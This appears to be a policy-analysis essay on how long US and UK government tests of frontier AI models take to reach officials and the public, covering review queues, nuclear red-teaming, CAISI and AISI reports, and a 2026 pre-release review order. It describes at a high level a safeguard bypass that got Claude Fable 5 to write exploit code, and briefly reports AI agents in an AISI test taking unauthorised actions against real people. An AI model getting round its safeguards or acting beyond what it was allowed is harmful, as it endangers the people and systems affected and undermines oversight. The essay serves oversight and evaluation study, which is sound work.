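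Some measures have no doubling time. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen linearly since September 2024, by 14 points a year. At that rate, the best score rises about 2.8 points during a 74-day review, or roughly a third of the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5.

### Why a small increase in work can mean a long wait

So far the review time has been a fixed number, but it depends on how busy the reviewers are. In the simplest standard model of a queue, the average time from submission to decision is

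*W* = 1/(*μ* − *λ*)

where *μ* is the number of items an office can clear in a month and *λ* is the number that arrive. An office that can clear ten items a month takes half a month on average if eight arrive. If 9.5 arrive, it takes two months. Submissions have risen by only 19%, but the wait is four times as long.

Reviewers still need about three days of work for each item, which spends the rest of the time waiting behind other items. Because submissions arrive irregularly, an office with little spare capacity can't easily catch up after a busy week. Raising its capacity from 10 to 11 items a month would cut the wait from two months to about 20 days.

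AI developers could easily create this much extra work. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released 17 flagships between mid-November 2025 and mid-November 2026, or about 1.4 a month. If the office received eight other drafts a month and also had to review one report on each new flagship, its average review time would rise from about 15 days to about 51. With 21 days of testing, no early access and a 75-day interval, the share of the model's time left at publication would fall from 52% to 4%. If the office received two reports on each flagship, drafts would arrive faster than it could review them, and the backlog would keep growing.

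One report per flagship may be an underestimate, because cheaper models, less restricted versions and updates under an old name may each need separate tests. If each test produces a new draft to review, testing to keep findings current could slow down the reviews.

The queue formula assumes that drafts arrive at random, that review times vary widely, and that the office works through one queue in order of arrival. If every draft took the same amount of work, the two-month wait would fall to about one month, but it would still climb steeply as the office approached its limit. A real office could also borrow staff when the backlog grew, or review urgent drafts first, which would shorten the wait for the AI findings but lengthen it for everything else. The formula gives a long-run average, which an office this close to its limit might take years to settle at, so waits in any one year could be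 much shorter or longer.

### Delay to officials and delay to everyone else

In these calculations, *R* is the time until everyone can read the finding. Officials with the right clearances may not have to wait. If testers at the NSA discover the water-plant attack, a cleared official who needs to know can read about it that afternoon, even if the public version takes 74 days.

With 30 days of early access and 21 days of testing, such an official would learn of the attack nine days before the model's release. That leaves time to ask the developer to postpone the release, or to strengthen the government's own networks. A slow prepublication review has little effect on these decisions, but there is less time for them if the testers start late or if the finding has to wait for another agency before it reaches the person in charge.

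The developer's engineers could also use those nine days to add a safeguard, but only if somebody tells them. If officials take 30 days to agree on what they can share, the engineers find out three weeks after release. The engineers don't need a public report, so the relevant delay is the time it takes to get a warning to a few people outside the government.

The programmer who repairs the pump software and the people who run the plants usually have less access to the secret. The date of the model's successor hardly matters to them. The number of days that the public can use the model before these workers hear about the flaw matters much more. That number is *E* + *R* − *A*, or 65 days with a 74-day review and 30 days of early access.

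Outside researchers, legislators and customers generally have to wait for publication. The delay affects whether researchers can check the test, whether a legislator debating a bill knows what current models can do, and which model a hospital or bank buys. It can also hurt the officials who read the finding on the first day, since they may act on a testing mistake for months before any outsider can notice it.

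AISI's estimate of the pace of progress in hacking shows how much the two delays can differ. During the three months in which AISI had its 4.7-month figure but hadn't published it, an outsider relying on the older public estimate would have expected the length of tasks that models could handle to grow by about 30%, while AISI's own figure implied about 56%. AISI gives no reason for the three-month delay, and secrecy may have had nothing to do with it. AISI says it tracks the trend to help governments prepare, and it works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises businesses, so some outsiders may have benefited from the figure before it was published.

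### Where the formula misleads

The formula assumes that a finding is fully useful until the successor appears and useless afterwards. That is a reasonable approximation for a claim about the developer's best model, but general security advice or a good test design may still be worth publishing when *s* is 0.

Old models also stay in service. If *L* is the time from a model's release to its retirement, then *L* is 491 days for GPT-5 in OpenAI's API. A finding about GPT-5 that came out 95 days after release would still have had 81% of its useful life left. A model with published weights may have no sensible value of *L*.

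The formula can also overestimate how long a finding stays valid. If a report finds that no public model can carry out the water-plant attack, one developer's 75-day release interval is probably too long, because any developer's next release might overturn the finding. *s* also doesn't account for changes the developer makes to the tested model before replacing it, which can make the finding wrong.

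The formula counts every day equally, although a warning is usually more useful in the first week than in the tenth, when attackers have had time to learn what the model can do. Nobody outside the developer knows *L* in advance. An official who began a 30-day review of a report on Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May 2026 might reasonably have expected to finish well before the model's successor appeared, but Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 twelve days into that review.

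## What classified testing of AI models has produced, and when

American officials have tested commercial AI models in classified settings since April 2024. The public has learned very little from those tests, and only after long waits. Results from unclassified tests have come out much faster. When officials published them at all, they usually did so within about a month of the model's release.

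### The nuclear tests

Claude 3 Sonnet, the middle model in Anthropic's Claude 3 family, was probably the first frontier model to enter a top secret environment. Anthropic released it in March 2024. In April, specialists at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, began to red-team it, which means trying to make it misbehave to find its weaknesses. They wanted to know whether it would reveal anything that could help somebody build a nuclear weapon.

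The public first heard about the tests seven months later, on 14 November 2024, from Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). By then the pilot programme also covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June, and was due to run until February 2025. Anthropic had already released an upgraded version of that model in October, so the version being tested may have been out of date before the tests were reported. The company didn't disclose any findings because the subject was sensitive.

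The first measured result came out on 21 August 2025, 16 months after the tests began. Anthropic announced a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations into categories, designed to pick out worrying questions about nuclear weapons. The company had retired Claude 3 Sonnet a month earlier and had released four newer Sonnet models (3.5, the upgraded 3.5, 3.7 and 4). Its flagship was Claude Opus 4.1, released 16 days earlier.

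The published result described how well a classifier based on NNSA's testing worked, but the public still doesn't know what NNSA found out about Claude itself. According to Anthropic, NNSA used its year of red-teaming to write a list of signs that distinguish a conversation about weapons from one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to see it. Anthropic then turned the list into a classifier, tested it on hundreds of artificial conversations and sent the scores to NNSA, whose experts checked them. This let them build and test the classifier without NNSA revealing its secrets or Anthropic handing over its users' conversations.

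In these tests the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful conversations, raised no false alarms, and labelled 96.2% of all conversations correctly. If every error was a missed harmful conversation, about 73% of the test conversations must have been harmful (3.8 ÷ 5.2 ≈ 0.73). In real use nearly all conversations are harmless, so false alarms matter much more than the test suggests. When Anthropic published these figures, it was already running the classifier on some of Claude's traffic and had seen false alarms there, for example when users discussed news about nuclear weapons in the Middle East. A second system that reviewed several flagged conversations together correctly labelled these as harmless.

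The main decision that the tests informed was whether to deploy the classifier. That decision came before the result was public, so the late announcement did not harm it. The classifier also stayed in use longer than the models that NNSA first tested, because it examines conversations, and the signs of a weapons query depend more on nuclear physics than on the version of Claude.

It is hard to say how much of the 16 months was due to secrecy. The red-teaming took about a year, which leaves roughly four months to build and check the classifier. Anthropic said the hardest part was working across the divide between a security agency and a private company, which suggests that secrecy added some time. But NNSA was also inventing a kind of test that nobody had run before. Other developers may now use the approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream*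 promises to release material only after careful expert review.

### The 2024 memorandum

President Biden tried to make such testing faster and more regular. On 24 October, two weeks before the presidential election, the White House (2024) issued a national security memorandum on AI that asked for "rapid systematic" tests of models' abilities in hacking and nuclear weapons work. It assigned the nuclear tests to the Department of Energy, classified cyber tests to the NSA, and unclassified tests to CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute. JD Supra's *President Biden Signs First National Security Memorandum Focused on AI* calculated calendar dates for the first two sets of deadlines, and the others are counted from the same starting date.

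| Deadline | Who | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 21 Feb 2025 (120 days) | NSA | Be able to run rapid classified tests of models' hacking ability |
| 21 Feb 2025 (120 days) | Energy | Seek to develop rapid tests for nuclear and radiological risks |
| 22 Apr 2025 (180 days) | Energy | Complete a first nuclear evaluation of a frontier model |
| 22 Apr 2025 (180 days) | CAISI | Pursue tests of at least two models before their release |
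| 22 May 2025 (210 days) | Energy, Homeland Security, CAISI | Plan classified tests for chemical and biological risks |
| 21 Jul 2025 (270 days) | Energy, CAISI | Send the president the first of their annual reports |

The Department of Energy had to finish its first nuclear evaluation within 30 days of NNSA receiving the model "at an appropriate classification level", so the limit didn't include the time needed to install a commercial model in a classified facility. Any agency that tested a model then had another 30 days to share the results with CAISI, the office that dealt with AI developers. Under these deadlines, a nuclear finding could take 60 days to reach CAISI, which is four-fifths of the typical time between releases in 2026.

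President Trump took office 88 days after the memorandum, before any of these deadlines. He left it in force until June 2026, when he replaced it with his own. In its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the change, the White House complained that the old memorandum had burdened the government with ideological mandates and made it dependent on single suppliers, complaints unrelated to the speed of testing.

CAISI had tested several unreleased models by May 2026, so it probably met its target of two, though perhaps late. There is much less evidence about the NSA and the Department of Energy. NNSA was still testing Claude in early 2025, but that work had begun before the memorandum. The annual reports went to the president and nobody had to publish them, so the agencies could have met every deadline without the public seeing any results.

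In June 2026, Executive Order 14409 directed the NSA and two other agencies to "develop and maintain" a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities (Budd, 2026, *CAISI Letter*). The instruction to develop a process suggests that the NSA had not built a rapid test by February 2025. But this evidence is weak, since a new administration might simply have wanted its own process.

### CAISI's agreements and the TRAINS taskforce

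CAISI's access to unreleased models began with agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI signed in August 2024. On 5 May 2026 it announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which gave it agreements with all the leading American developers except Meta. A spokesperson told Axios that the two older agreements were continuing on updated terms (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*).

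The new agreements cover tests before and after release. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reported that the models "will be tested in classified environments", but NIST said only that the agreements "support" such testing, so some tests may not involve classified information. Later that month the Department of Commerce removed the details of the agreements from its website without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

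CAISI gets much of its classified expertise from the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it set up on 20 November 2024, less than a month after Biden's memorandum. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the first members, including the NSA, the Pentagon's AI office, the National Institutes of Health, and the Department of Energy with ten of its laboratories. More than ten agencies were taking part by May 2026. Members share equipment and experts, and they work together to develop tests and to red-team models on subjects from nuclear weapons to critical infrastructure. The water-plant tester could ask a colleague on the taskforce whether her finding touched another agency's secrets before she wrote her report. NIST hasn't published results under the taskforce's name, so outsiders can't tell how often such conversations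 save time.

NIST's figure of more than 40 completed evaluations comes from the same announcement in May. By then, about five public reports on particular models had appeared, covering seven models in total. NIST doesn't explain how it counts evaluations, but even if each of those models counted as a separate evaluation, more than four-fifths of the evaluations would have been unpublished.

### How soon results came out

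The table gives the main public evaluations by CAISI and its British counterpart, AISI, for which the dates are known.

| Tester | Model | Released or announced | Results published | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | 22 Oct 2024 | By 20 Nov 2024 | 29 or fewer |
| Both | OpenAI o1 | 5 Dec 2024 | 18 Dec 2024 | 13 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V3.1 | 21 Aug 2025 | 30 Sep 2025 | 40 |
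| CAISI | Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 Nov 2025 | 12 Dec 2025 | 36 |
| AISI | Claude Mythos Preview | 7 Apr 2026 | 13 Apr 2026 | 6 |
| AISI | GPT-5.5 | 24 Apr 2026 | 30 Apr 2026 | 6 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Apr 2026 | 1 May 2026 | 30 or fewer |
| Both | Kimi K3 | 16 Jul 2026 | 23 Jul 2026 | 7 |
| AISI | GPT-6 Astra (supply-chain attacks) | 3 Sep 2026 | 28 Sep 2026 | 25 |

Some of these dates are limits rather than exact dates. NIST's publications list places *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* just before the TRAINS announcement, so the evaluation appeared by 20 November 2024. DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026, according to Digital Today, and CAISI tested it that month.

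The median is at most 25 days, or a third of a typical release interval. Only DeepSeek V3.1 already had a successor when its results came out. Any official review of these reports must have been quick or taken place during testing. But the table leaves out every evaluation that officials withheld, and those may include the ones reviewers found most difficult.

CAISI's reports on Chinese models appeared sooner each time, although the last, on Kimi K3, was a shorter, preliminary assessment that CAISI shared with the British. The model completed The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network, in one of ten attempts. NIST published the assessment four days before Moonshot AI planned to release the model's weights, so defenders had only a few days' warning before anyone could download a copy.

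A comparison can also go out of date when newer versions of the reference models are released. NIST's report on Kimi K2 Thinking compared the Chinese model with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. By the time the report was published, OpenAI had released GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and Anthropic had released Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5. The conclusion that Kimi lagged behind the American models still held, but the report understated the gap.

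CAISI avoided this in its next evaluation. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) included scores for GPT-5.5, which had reached OpenAI's API only a week earlier, so CAISI must have either run those tests within days or had early access to the model. CAISI also corrected a recent claim by DeepSeek, whose own figures put V4 Pro level with American models about two months old. CAISI's tests, some of them private, put it about eight months behind.

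These reports could help a business decide whether to use a Chinese model, but not help anyone decide whether to release an American one. Even CAISI's private advice on American releases seems to have had little effect. Transformer reported that CAISI apparently tested Anthropic's Mythos model days before the government blocked access to it in June, but that the results had little influence on what happened.

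### What the British publish

AISI publishes results on American models, including some that most people can't use. If the tests behind its first report on Claude Mythos Preview took three weeks, AISI must have had the model at least 15 days before the announcement, even if review took no time. AISI's May update on a later version came 27 days before Anthropic released a model of that class for general use.

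GPT-5.5 was already on sale when AISI published its results on 30 April, as Willison (2026) noted that day. The delay was also six days, but this time anyone could use a model about as good at hacking as Mythos. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported AISI's view that such skills were emerging as a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy. If so, a developer could release a dangerous model without having trained it to hack, and early tests would be the best chance of noticing the danger.

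AISI has also disclosed embarrassing news fairly promptly. In a test on 28 July, AI agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the internet, and AISI had made this public by early August. Neither of the models involved, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, was commercially available in the form AISI tested, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*.

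But AISI doesn't publish everything. Its April report on Mythos Preview covered only hacking, although AISI also studies chemical and biological risks. The report gave success rates, such as 73% on expert-level tasks, and the number of steps the model completed, without explaining how an attacker could reproduce these results. The water-plant tester could publish her result in the same way.

More of the detail seems to reach the developers. Transformer found that the safety documents for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities discovered by the UK AISI and none from CAISI. CAISI may have reported vulnerabilities on condition that the developers kept them confidential, so their absence doesn't prove that it found nothing. AISI has also tightened its own security, and a list of its posts includes one from 1 October on a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous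 capabilities.

### Secrecy, staffing or access

AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer. The Associated Press gave a higher funding ratio, but it left out a government loan to CAISI. CAISI also lost its director within days in April, and his replacement resigned a few months later, ABC News reported.

This could explain why CAISI tests fewer models or tests them less thoroughly, but not why finished work stays private. CAISI published its report on DeepSeek V4 Pro without British help, within a month of the model's release. Summarizing an American model's results would take a few more days at most.

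CAISI had early access to American models and has published almost nothing about them, so lack of access is an even weaker explanation for its silence. The terms of that access could matter more, since a developer might share a model only if CAISI promised to keep the results confidential. But AISI relies on the same companies' cooperation and still publishes, so the companies evidently don't object to every public report.

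Access probably helps explain AISI's speed. It published on Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 within six days in the spring, but its September post on GPT-6 Astra took 25 days. The reports that Anthropic and OpenAI might withhold new models from it came out in between. The longer delay is consistent with a loss of early access. But the September test measured something different, how often the model attacked without permission, and AISI may simply have started it later.

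For CAISI, the best explanation is that officials decided what it could publish. White House officials ordered the June halt to its reports while they put the new executive order into effect. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarised the *Wall Street Journal*, the officials were worried about attackers using models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was to keep testing internally. On 26 June Senator Ted Budd asked the administration to let CAISI publish where possible, citing its work on the weaknesses of Chinese models. The Kimi K3 report came out four weeks later.

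However, the June instruction can't fully explain the silence about American models, because CAISI had published no full evaluation of one in the 18 months between its o1 report of December 2024 and the pause. The administration's 2025 AI Action Plan also gave CAISI less reason to publish evaluations of American models than of Chinese ones. In its account of the plan, NIST says CAISI must publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models, but for American systems it mentions only a duty to assess their capabilities. Some critics told the Associated Press they feared that officials would mute findings to please the technology industry. That motive would explain the pattern as well as security concerns do, and the public evidence isn't enough to distinguish between them.

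Formal classification may have had little to do with it, since officials can halt reports that contain no secrets. They can't stop an outside partner from publishing so easily. In October 2026 the company Scale AI released DualChem, a test of 600 chemistry questions that it had developed with the centre under an agreement from February 2025. Scale published the results, although the government had chosen the subject. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Scale ran the test on about 30 frontier models and found that they usually answered questions even when they recognised that the answer might be misused.

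Secrecy is the best explanation for why the nuclear test findings about Claude were never published. NNSA works with Restricted Data, and Anthropic cited the sensitivity of the work as its reason for withholding them. The classified cyber tests are harder to judge because the NSA hasn't said which models it has tested or when. CAISI hasn't dated most of its evaluations either, so it's impossible to tell whether a typical unpublished report has spent a long time waiting for permission or whether nobody ever asked to publish it.

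## The United States' review of unreleased models in 2026

In June 2026 the White House issued Executive Order 14409, which called for a voluntary review of up to 30 days so that officials could test a powerful new model before its first outside users got it. Before the review process was ready, officials forced one flagship model off the market for 19 days and delayed the full release of another by 13. They finished the rules at the end of July but haven't published them, which makes it very hard for outsiders to tell whether reviews finish on time.

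### What the order requires

President Trump signed the order on 2 June and gave three agencies 60 days to set up the review: the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. Under the order, they must build the classified test for covered frontier models. The NSA's director makes the final decision after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, CISA and others.

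The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days and work with them to choose "trusted partners" to get the model early. Officials can't treat these provisions as authority for a compulsory licence.

News reports often misstated when the 30 days end. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) placed them before public release, and Breaking Defense (2026) wrote "30 days prior to publication". Under the order, they come before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners". The public release comes after this narrower one, as the law firm Skadden explained in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026). The order does not limit the time between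 the two releases.

The partner stage gives official testers more time before the public can use the model. OpenAI's partners had GPT-5.6 for 13 days before its public release. If officials had a model for 30 days and partners then had it for 13, testers would have 43 days of early access. With 21 days of testing and a 74-day secrecy review, a finding would come out 52 days after public release, instead of 65 if the public got the model on day 30. About 31% of a 75-day release interval would remain, compared with 13% without the partner stage.

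Partners can also use the time to protect themselves. Under the order, agencies are to help organisations such as local utilities get AI security tools, including covered models where appropriate. A water company could look for the flaw in its own pumps before attackers had the model. The order also created a clearinghouse to coordinate software repairs. The White House announced it as GOLD EAGLE on 14 July, 12 days after it was due.

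Several other steps have no time limit, including the NSA's decision on whether a model is covered and the stage when officials share their assessments with developers. If the NSA took two weeks to decide and the developer waited for the decision before starting the review, partners would get the model after 44 days. The order also has no provision for what happens if testers need more than 30 days.

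Deciding whether to classify a finding could take the whole window. If a tester found the water-plant attack on day ten, the agency would have until day 40 to decide whether to classify it, and by then the trusted partners could already be using the model.

### How 90 days became 30

The version of the executive order that Trump planned to sign on 21 May gave the government 90 days, according to CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*. He cancelled the ceremony a few hours beforehand. He told reporters that the United States was ahead of China in AI and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead" (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026, *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*).

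The order Trump signed 12 days later was largely similar apart from the shorter window. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the change as a likely compromise between officials worried about security and others more sympathetic to the technology industry. Politico called it the industry's "latest victory", as quoted in Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

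According to a single unnamed source in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who still had influence with the president, secured the 30-day window and kept the review voluntary while others pushed to make it compulsory. CyberScoop and CSIS both describe the May draft as voluntary too, so the compulsory version probably never reached the text that Trump was due to sign. The companies reportedly wanted about 14 days, but that figure is unconfirmed and does not appear in any of these three accounts.

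The officials who wanted a long window hoped to test models more independently. A former federal official who had seen the draft told CyberScoop that companies had done "a lot of hand holding" in earlier evaluations, explaining what they expected a model to do, but that the government now felt ready to take the model and work out the rest itself. Testing without the developer's guidance presumably takes more time.

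Others worried that slow scrutiny would hold back American developers. Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University and a former policy fellow with a Senate committee, told Binkley and O'Brien that testing the most capable models before release was a "reasonable idea". She also thought it could greatly hinder innovation and slow development.

A 90-day window would have been longer than 12 of the 17 release intervals measured across Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so a developer would often have had its next model ready while officials were still testing the previous one. With 17 flagships a year, officials would have had an average of about 4.2 models under review at once (17 × 90 ÷ 365), compared with 1.4 under a 30-day window. These figures assume that every flagship is covered and that officials use all the time allowed, but they suggest that the 90-day plan needed far more testers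 than the government had.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order. It gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive security work. At 5:21pm on 12 June, the company received a directive that barred all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff, from using either model. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

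Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that the directive came from the Department of Commerce. The department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, according to the nonprofit Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a later lawsuit over government records. The directive relied on export control authority, which normally restricts sales of sensitive goods and technology abroad. The government had never used that authority to control access to an AI model.

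Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. If they used the public version, their finding led to a national order within three days. That is much faster than any review of a written report described so far.

Resolving the problem took much longer. The government approved Mythos 5 for some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 19 days. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon and trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong. The company doesn't say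 how long each step took.

The way officials shared the evidence may have caused some delay, because engineers can begin a repair sooner if they know exactly what to fix. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter didn't explain the security concern, and the company at first received only verbal evidence. Anthropic had reviewed a report that it believed was behind the directive, but it couldn't be sure.

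The public learned about the evidence mainly from Anthropic. On the day of the directive, the company said the technique was narrow and exposed minor, previously known flaws. On 30 June it added that less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. It also said that every model it tested, even its small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If Anthropic is right, the suspension protected very little, because those models stayed available throughout.

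The government might still have had good reason to act. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* points out that Anthropic had decided the same model was too dangerous for general release without its safeguards. A bypass could therefore have been very serious. Anthropic says this bypass gave no access to the most dangerous abilities, but it had a strong commercial interest in that conclusion, and its posts describe Amazon's report without reproducing it.

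The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, gave little detail when access to Fable 5 returned. He wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*.

The suspension also showed that testing before release doesn't protect a developer from intervention afterwards. The US government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. A developer that completes the 30-day review could presumably still face a directive three days after release if someone finds a new bypass.

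### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had more warning, as it had been discussing GPT-5.6 with the administration since before the Fable suspension, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. The White House offices responsible for cyber and science policy then asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small group of approved partners. Axios called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

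A source told Axios that officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. The limited preview began on 26 June and lasted 13 days, until OpenAI made the model generally available on 9 July (OpenAI, *GPT‑5.6*, 2026). This was close to the "couple of weeks" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested to his staff.

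Quartz (2026) reported about 20 partners. CAISI evaluated the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions. Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" in which officials raised concerns and the company resolved them. Staff and officials could talk directly, so they didn't have to wait for anyone to clear a report for publication.

The public again had to rely on the developer for evidence. When the preview began, OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) gave test scores and referred readers to a longer safety document. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and some components of an attack but didn't produce a complete working attack by itself. Because CAISI's reports had been halted, outsiders had no official results to compare with OpenAI's.

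| | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| What officials did | Imposed export controls | Asked for a limited release |
| When they acted | 3 days after public release | Before release |
| How long the public went without the model | 19 days | 13 days |
| Share of the time from first release to successor | 23% | 19% |
| Main public evidence | Anthropic's account of the bypass and its own tests | OpenAI's test scores and safety document |

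Both restrictions ended in less than 30 days, but Anthropic had one known bypass to fix, and OpenAI had spent several weeks testing its safeguards before the preview began. A government team that received an unfamiliar model and had to look for every serious danger might need much longer.

### The unpublished framework

According to the Center for AI Safety, the *Financial Times* reported in early July that the White House might publish a more systematic process within days, but it did not. Officials completed the framework by the deadline at the end of the month, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave feedback on a draft. On 3 August a White House official told Axios that the framework was finished but wouldn't describe its contents. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the official said the government wouldn't necessarily share information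 widely, even if it was unclassified.

The next day, officials went through the framework with a selected group of companies. It covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose a national security risk, according to people briefed on the meetings who were cited in Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). The framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or the kind of risk that counts. Models with published weights are exempt, although officials told the companies they were considering adding them, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*.

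During the 30 days, developers would limit their own employees' access to the model, keep it in a high-security environment and log who used it. Officials from several parts of the administration would review the model. They could bring more expertise than a single office has, but they might have to wait for one another. Referrals between agencies are a major cause of delay in prepublication review.

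Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. This avoids testing a version the public will never use, but it leaves the developer less time to act on the results. If testers find a serious problem on day 25 in a model that was almost ready for release when testing began, the developer may have to postpone a launch its customers already expect.

#### Whether developers can plan

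The largest developers know much more than everybody else because they helped with the draft, attended the meeting and can ask the government whether a particular model is covered. They can therefore leave 30 days in their schedule, though they can't be sure how long the NSA will take to answer or how long the partner stage will last.

Smaller developers and customers know less about the framework. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that much of the industry still didn't know the covered models, thresholds or trusted partners. Many companies with less advanced models will probably fall outside the framework, but they can't check this. A bank that wants early access to a new model to test its own systems doesn't know how or when officials will choose partners.

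### The lawsuit over the records

On 7 August, Protect Democracy asked four parts of the government for the framework's text, its legal authority and the names of its participants, and requested fast treatment. Ten days later, the Office of the National Cyber Director, which holds many of the records, replied that it would need more than 20 days because it lacked the staff and resources to find and review them.

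Protect Democracy sued on 1 September, asking the court to order the agencies to finish searching for records by 15 September and to release them, or justify withholding them, by 30 September. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) argues that officials review each new model under rules that outsiders cannot examine in time to matter. Developers release new models every few weeks or months, so information about how the reviews work could be stale within weeks. Several more rounds of releases would pass before an ordinary lawsuit ended.

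More than two dozen organisations from the left and the right also asked the White House to publish the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). Later that month the government and Protect Democracy reached an agreement about the records, but the administration declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

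On 30 October, officials refused to release any of the 30 records they had found, which total 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). One is the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July. Another is a draft of the executive order from 24 May, three days after Trump cancelled the signing. The other 28 are messages to AI developers, nearly all emails, that identify partners cleared to use a covered model before its release.

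Officials cited three exemptions for the framework, including the one for national security. That exemption applies only to classified information, which is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. Officials may have classified the framework later, or classified only part of it. The letter's warning of "grave damage to national security" doesn't match the standard for any of the three classification levels. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on whether the exemptions apply.

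Officials took 84 days to refuse a request for 60 pages. During that time, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each released a new flagship model. If a court eventually orders publication, the framework may still be useful, because rules can outlast the models that officials review under them. But publication will come too late for anyone who wanted to know how officials handled those three releases.

### Models released since August

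Release dates give some clues about how the framework has worked. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, 28 days after the meeting with companies. A full 30-day review would have had to start before the meeting, even if partners got no separate time with the model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 30 days after the meeting, starting with a limited set of organisations. This fits the sequence the order sets out, but only if the review started by the day of the meeting.

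Either review could have begun in July, because both companies already gave CAISI early access under separate agreements, and either could have taken less than the 30-day maximum. A full review was possible before the releases of Gemini 4 Argon in October and Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, but the timing doesn't show whether any of them had one.

The withheld messages are better evidence that officials were approving partners. They run from 25 June, the day before the GPT-5.6 preview, to 17 September, two weeks after the release of GPT-6 Astra, so officials were approving partners before the framework existed and continued after it was finished. The public list doesn't show which models the messages concern or how long the developers had waited for an answer.

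The framework hasn't obviously slowed the releases. The five flagships since August came a median of 75 days after their predecessors, the same as the median for all 17 intervals. However, a review of constant length would delay every model equally, so it would lengthen only the first interval. A review that took place during the developer's own safety tests might not affect the release dates.

To check whether a review met the limit, an outsider would need to know when officials received the model and when partners first got it. The second date sometimes becomes public, but the first usually doesn't. A developer could publish both dates unless the framework's nondisclosure terms, which the public hasn't seen, forbid it.

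### Is 30 days too short?

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned in July that the review could miss serious risks if it is too brief. The warning is plausible, but the time testers need depends heavily on what they are looking for.

Before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic, the US government, AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours trying to get past its safeguards. Amazon's researchers still found a bypass that worried officials enough to suspend the model within days. This makes Fable 5 the obvious example for people who want more time for testing before release. Another 60 days of private testing might have found this bypass, or a different one, but far more people can look for weaknesses once a model is public than any official team could employ.

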